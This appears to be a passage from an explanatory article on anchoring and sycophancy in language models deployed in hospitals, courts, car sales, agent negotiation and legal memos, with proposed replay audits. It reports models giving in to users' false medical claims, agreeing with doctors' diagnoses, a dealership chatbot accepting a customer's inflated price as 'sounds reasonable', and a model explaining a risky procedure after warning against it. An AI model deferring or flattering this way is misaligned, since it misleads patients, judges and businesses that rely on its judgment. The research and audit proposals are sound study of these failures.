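If the first model agrees with the doctor, the doctor's confidence should rise from 60 to 86 percent, because 48 of the 56 patients on whom they agree have a clot. If the second model agrees, it should rise only to 63 percent. A doctor who mistakes the second kind of agreement for the first is overconfident by 23 percentage points. The second model also agrees with 34 of the doctor's 40 mistakes, compared with 8 for the first.

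The error grows if the doctor tells a second chatbot the same suspicion and it also agrees. Each independent agreement would multiply the odds of a clot by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, taking them from 1.5 to 6 and then to 24, or 96 percent. But agreement from a chatbot that was told the suspicion multiplies the odds by only 95 ÷ 85, or about 1.12. After two such agreements, the probability of a clot is 65 percent at most, and lower if the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

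Disagreement is still informative in this example. When the model contradicts a diagnosis it has read, the probability of a clot falls from 60 to 33 percent. But the model does this for only 9 of the 100 patients.

Models differ in how readily they adopt a user's opinion. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always gave in when clinicians argued for another disease, whether the clinicians were right or wrong. Models may give in to doctors more than to other users. In the longer conversations of *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds that a model gave in to a false medical claim were 2.62 times as high for users presented as physicians as for those presented as laypeople.

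Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that a perfectly logical user can fall into this loop without any confirmation bias. In their analysis, the user states a hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples that would be likely if it were true. The user's only mistake is believing that the examples come from the world at large, and they update on them correctly given that belief. Each user grows more certain, but users as a group get no closer to the truth. For example, if six of ten doctors suspect a clot and four suspect pneumonia, agreeable replies could make all ten more confident while leaving the split at six to four.

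In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule, so it wouldn't show them that the guess was wrong.

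When the chatbot behaved normally, 5.9 percent of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. For another group, the chatbot presented random sequences of even numbers, chosen without regard to the participant's guess. In that group, 29.5 percent found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. These participants had good reason to lose confidence, because many of the sequences contradicted their guesses.

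This study seems to come closest to measuring the whole loop, from the person's first view, to a reply that depends on it, to the resulting change in confidence. But the task was an abstract puzzle with nothing at stake, and the chatbot supplied examples rather than a second opinion. Doctors also have training and other evidence that might make them more sceptical.

No study of clinicians seems to have measured all of these steps together. Everett and colleagues come close. Of the doctors who answered before the model, 97 percent said that its recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses, but 96 percent of those who saw the model's analysis first said the same. The researchers didn't check whether confidence rose most when the model had repeated the doctor's diagnoses.

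Researchers could directly test whether doctors discount a model's agreement when the model has already seen their diagnosis. Doctors would record a diagnosis and their confidence in it, and researchers would randomly assign whether the model saw that diagnosis before replying. The doctors would know whether it had, and would state their confidence again after reading the reply. If agreement raised confidence equally in both groups, the doctors would be failing to discount it. The same design would work for valuers, who could enter a tentative price. Researchers could also vary the tentative price to calculate an anchoring index for the model's reply, and vary the reply to calculate one for the valuer's final figure.

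## How far the experiments match systems in use

An anchor that sways a model in an experiment may have no effect in a real court or shop. It changes a real decision only if four conditions hold:

- The anchor is in the input that the system sends to the model.
- The deployed model, with its actual prompt and settings, responds to the anchor.
- The surrounding software doesn't remove the effect, for example by deleting the number or capping the output.
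- The person or program that acts on the output doesn't correct it.

In the simplest case, the effects multiply. Suppose that raising a prosecutor's demand by 10 months raises a model's suggested sentence by 4 months, the software passes the suggestion on unchanged, and the judge moves half as far as the suggestion does. The sentence rises by 10 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2 months. A judge who also reads the demand might have added 3 months without any model, for a total rise of 5 months. Most of the experiments measure only the model's response to the demand, which is 0.4 in this example.

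### Courts

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen, China, that systematically uses a language model to write judicial opinions. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasons for it, and the judge revises those reasons into the final judgment. The judge's initial decision is the anchor. It is always in the input and the model is supposed to adopt it, so an anchoring index near 1 would show only that the model follows instructions.

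The risk is that a judge who reads fluent reasons for an eight-month sentence will become more confident in it, even though the model could have written equally fluent reasons for six months. The court could test this by having the model also argue for a shorter and a longer sentence, and seeing how often judges changed their minds.

Judges may have little time for such comparisons. The Shenzhen court says that each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025 with the help of its AI system, or about three per working day (Zheng, 2026). That was 249 more than in 2024. The court also says that dozens more Chinese cities will adopt the system.

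About six civil judges in Los Angeles began using a tool called Learned Hand in February 2026 to summarise motions and draft tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Judges may see the model's draft before they decide, so an amount claimed in the filings could influence the draft and, through it, the judge. But many motions don't involve setting an amount, so there is often no figure for a numerical anchor to shift.

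That would change if the tool moved into sentencing. LAist reports that documents point to possible uses in criminal cases, and the legal blog Abusive Discretion says the Los Angeles contract includes a plan to assess them. The tool uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so testing only one of these models wouldn't be enough.

Prosecutors in the Jinghai district of Tianjin already use a model for a task closer to the sentencing experiments. According to Global Times, their DeepSeek model compares a dangerous driving case with others in a database and generates a range for the sentence and the fine. If a prosecutor's demand comes from that range, the model has helped to create the anchor that the judge sees. The database could also preserve old anchors. If earlier demands pushed up past sentences, the ranges built from those sentences would be too high, even if the current file contained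 no suggested number.

Quebec's courts have tried to rule out such effects. Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that the courts' joint guidelines let judges use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have written, but not to analyse facts, determine outcomes or draft reasons. A judge who followed the Shenzhen procedure would break these rules even if they had first decided the case alone.

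The evidence that a system's output can change actual sentences comes from risk scores rather than language models. The Virginia study described by Tulane University covered more than 50,000 convictions. Recommending alternatives to jail raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding jail by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. About 26 percent of the offenders whom judges jailed against the recommendation reoffended, compared with 14 percent of those who received the recommended alternative. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong to overrule the system, because they may have recognised the riskier offenders, or jail itself may have made reoffending more likely.

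### Hospitals

Shenzhen Government Online reports that large models in 30 of the city's top hospitals have helped to diagnose more than 100,000 complex cases in early tumour screening. Routine screening starts without a suspected disease, so a model that receives only a scan has no diagnosis to anchor on. A request form that names a suspected tumour would give it one, much as triage notes that mentioned heart failure gave emergency doctors a diagnosis to anchor on.

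The dental radiology experiment is the closest match. In it, a wrong diagnosis in the prompt made chatbots less accurate, especially if it came from a specialist. A system built for screening may respond differently, and its software could withhold the suspected diagnosis until the model has recorded its own reading. The number of cases a system has handled doesn't indicate how well it resists anchors or how often doctors correct it.

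### A car dealer's chatbot

In 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto to buy back his 2021 BMW X3. He exchanged messages with "Quinn", a chatbot he took for an employee. It offered him $27,162.79 in Canadian dollars, exactly what he still owed on his car loan, although the dealership put the car's value closer to $20,000, according to Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026). According to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*, when he asked for $28,000 instead, the chatbot answered that this "sounds reasonable".

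According to the Miami Herald, the dealership's sales manager said that the chatbot had mistaken the loan balance for the car's buyback value. If so, the chatbot put the wrong number in the offer, and the loan balance did not shift any estimate of the car's value. Without that explanation, the offer would look like complete adoption of a nearly irrelevant anchor, because a loan balance depends on the owner's deposit and repayments and is a poor guide to what the car is worth.

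The dealership could test whether the chatbot confuses the balance with the car's value by rerunning the conversation with balances of $15,000 and $35,000 and asking a copy of the chatbot what each figure means. If the chatbot confuses the two, it should offer the balance each time and identify it as the car's value. If it identifies the balance correctly but still offers more when the balance is higher, it is anchoring. Confusing the figures also doesn't explain why the chatbot welcomed a price above its own offer, which looks more like deference.

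No software check stopped the offer, though a limit tied to an independent valuation would have. An employee noticed the mistake and phoned to withdraw the offer, but Giacomelli had already accepted it. The dealership paid the original amount after CBC News contacted it. A human check has to come before the system makes a commitment, and BMW Toronto now lets only employees make buyback offers. The incident can't show how common such errors are, because it made the news only after a customer complained, and a customer who is offered too little may never know of the error.

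### Agents that trade real goods

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a smaller experiment, provides a more detailed record of agents' offers and prices. In it, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised and haggled for them for a week in December 2025, without asking them to approve any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

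Sellers who had told their agents to bargain aggressively asked for about $26 more on average, and their items sold for roughly $6 more. The ratio of these figures, 0.23, isn't an anchoring index because the sellers chose their own asking prices, and people with better goods probably ask for more. The $6 also leaves out items that didn't sell, perhaps because their asking prices were too high. The aggressive instructions had no significant effect after Anthropic accounted for asking prices.

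The researchers also ran three parallel markets with the same people and goods, but nothing was actually exchanged. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. An Opus agent opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid for it. A Haiku agent opened at $40 for the same ruby and got $35. The final prices differed by $30 and the opening prices by only $20, so the rival bids or the seller's skill must explain part of the gap.

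In another sale, an Opus agent asked $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint, $65. The buyer's agent had already advertised a budget of up to $100, which may have encouraged the seller to hold out for more. When Haiku represented the same seller, the same buyer got the bike for $38.

Parallel markets would also make a good test of anchoring. Researchers could use the same model in every market, randomly raise or lower each item's asking price by 20 percent in each market, and compare the sale prices and the share of items sold.

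Owners might not have corrected bad deals even if they could have. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, and the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. A company spending its own money might check deals more carefully than employees trading inexpensive items.

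### Real police reports

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo had GPT-3.5-Turbo write legal memos from 20 real police reports of arrests for shoplifting and drug offences. They made a second version of each report with a planted legal flaw, such as unconstitutional conduct by the police, and also varied the suspect's name and race. The model wrote more than 140,000 memos, each with a score for how strongly the case favoured filing charges.

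Some prompts came from a prosecutor and others from a defence lawyer, each in a short and a detailed version. The table shows average scores for Black suspects, calculated from the published regression. A score above 50 favours charges. Scores for White suspects were less than half a point higher.

| Prompt | No planted flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, defence | 73.9 | 38.6 |
| Detailed, prosecutor | 80.5 | 48.7 |
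| Short, defence | 84.5 | 69.5 |
| Short, prosecutor | 87.9 | 60.2 |

With the short prompts, which a hurried lawyer is more likely to write, the average score favoured charges even when the case had a severe flaw. With the detailed defence prompt, minor and moderate flaws lowered scores by only about 4 to 6 points. One memo acknowledged that the substance hadn't tested positive for cocaine but still predicted that the prosecution would go ahead.

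The planted flaws are the best evidence of a lean toward prosecution. A score of 80 for an unaltered report may be reasonable, depending on what experienced prosecutors would do with the case. The high scores from the defence prompts are weaker evidence, because those prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, and a model could predict charges correctly without favouring them.

None of this tests anchoring, because the researchers never varied a suggested outcome. A model that scores a case 80 whether a supervisor suggests charges or dismissal leans toward prosecution but isn't anchored on the suggestion. Another model might score it 70 after a suggestion of charges and 30 after a suggestion of dismissal, which would show no lean on average but a 40-point effect from the suggestion. The researchers could test for anchoring by adding a supervisor's note to the same police reports,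 suggesting charges in one version and dismissal in another.

Pulvino and colleagues worry about anchoring in the prosecutor who reads the memo, rather than in the model. An overworked prosecutor might start from the model's recommendation and adjust too little. The study didn't have prosecutors read the memos, so this is a plausible risk rather than a finding.

### Real patients' questions

*MedRedFlag* shows that patients put mistaken diagnoses and other false assumptions into their questions. The researchers searched 33,090 exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. They kept 1,103, about 3 percent, in which the clinician corrected the patient's assumption instead of simply answering. They then gave 100 of these questions to five models.

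| Model | Corrected a false assumption | Still answered the question as asked | Still did so when given a list of the false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

The first two columns overlap, so GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61 percent of its replies (88 + 73 − 100). In one example, a patient with diabetes and a red toe asked how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warned against trying if the toe was red, then explained how to do it anyway.

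Such a reply may involve no anchoring, since the model can judge the danger correctly and still give the instructions. Listing the false assumptions in the prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it, so detecting an anchor is not enough to stop it from shaping the answer. The patient who reads the reply already believes the assumption and may have no clinician to correct it. In three of ten GPT-5 replies that physicians reviewed, the correction made up at most 5 percent of the text.

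These rates apply only to questions with a false assumption. The test also can't show how often a model challenges a patient who is right, which matters to anyone trying to make models more sceptical.

### What the experiments leave out

The experiments on sentencing, diagnosis, prices and bargaining don't cover the strongest models available in December 2026. The newest general-purpose models in those experiments were GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, both tested in medical conversations. Jhang tested the more recent GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but only on factual questions and simple everyday decisions.

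Experiments on older models probably overstate anchoring in current systems, since evidence order and old share prices influenced newer models less. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception in the grading experiment. Operators also often choose small, cheap models, and the older results may be a better guide to those.

Short invented cases probably exaggerate the effect of a number that appears once, because the number makes up more of a one-page case than of a file with hundreds of pages. But a real file may repeat a damages claim in the complaint, the motions and the expert reports, which could restore some of its influence.

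Familiar questions probably hide anchoring, because the model may already know the answer. This could affect tests based on medical licensing exams and *MedRedFlag*, whose questions had been online for years. A model might also recognise a famous experiment, and could then either avoid the known error or reproduce it.

Requiring a single number probably inflates the anchoring effect. A deployed assistant can ask for more information, give a range or decline to answer, but a model that has to name a figure without a firm estimate may use the one in the prompt. A narrow answer scale, like the one Jev had, reduces the effect because it limits how far an answer can move.

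Most experiments also don't let the model search or use other tools. They probably overstate anchoring in cases where a search would have found sentencing statistics or comparable sales, because these would give the model a firmer estimate of its own. They also miss the anchoring that a search would introduce by finding the seller's asking price.

Retrieval had mixed effects in *MedRedFlag*. When the researchers added five passages from medical texts to each question, all five models answered fewer questions as asked. MedGemma-27B went from answering 74 percent as asked to 43 percent, but it also corrected a false assumption in fewer replies, down from 71 to 36 percent.

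Without an agreed correct sentence or price, researchers can still measure how far a suggestion moves a model's answer, but it is harder to judge how much of that movement is a mistake. Counting all of it as error overstates anchoring when the suggestion is informative. Using past decisions as the correct answers can hide anchoring if similar suggestions influenced those decisions.

### Replaying past cases

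An operator can avoid many of these problems by rerunning its own past cases with the anchor removed, raised and lowered. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) uses a simple version of this method, in which a model reads each shopping conversation twice, once in full and once without dollar amounts and common phrases about budgets. But deleting every amount also deletes useful facts, so an audit should change only the anchor and anything calculated from it, such as a monthly loan payment.

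Each version should go through the complete system, including its searches, filters and limits. Staff who did not handle the original case should then decide what to do with the output, as they would in normal work, and each should see only one version. The archived decision can't replace their decisions, because the person who made it had seen the original anchor.

For a car dealer, the results might look like this invented example, in which the loan balance is $5,000 lower or higher than in the original conversation:

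| Version | System's average offer | Average price that staff approve |
|---|---|---|
| No loan balance | $20,100 | $20,050 |
| Balance lowered by $5,000 | $20,200 | $20,100 |
| Balance raised by $5,000 | $21,000 | $20,300 |

The system's anchoring index is (21,000 − 20,200) ÷ 10,000 = 0.08, and the index for approved prices is (20,300 − 20,100) ÷ 10,000 = 0.02, so staff removed three quarters of the effect. The version without a balance shows whether mentioning any balance raises the offer, as mentioning any price did for GPT-5.4 Mini's T-shirts.

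The audit needs enough cases to detect effects of this size. If the difference between the high and low versions has a standard deviation of $3,000 across cases, then 225 cases give a standard error of 3,000 ÷ √225 = $200 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about $400 either way. That is precise enough to detect the $800 shift in offers, but not a $200 shift in approved prices. Running each case more often would reduce the random variation in the model's answers, but it can't replace a wider range of cases.

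If software automatically accepts any price below $20,500, the operator should also count how many decisions change.

A hospital can test a model for anchoring on past cases with confirmed diagnoses by suggesting the correct disease, a plausible wrong one or none, since a diagnosis can't be raised or lowered like a number. A court can change the prosecutor's demand in closed cases, say in some versions that the same number came from a dice roll, and have judges decide the cases again as an exercise.

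Negotiations and patient interviews are harder to replay. If the model makes a different offer or asks a different question, the old transcript doesn't contain the other person's reply to that. The operator can replay the conversation up to the model's first response, but going further requires a simulated partner or a live trial.

Operators should repeat the audit whenever a supplier changes the model. Courts also need somewhere to run it without sending confidential files to an outside service. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Martin (2026) proposes a secure, judiciary-controlled system for testing frontier models. It would be well suited to replaying cases for the audit.
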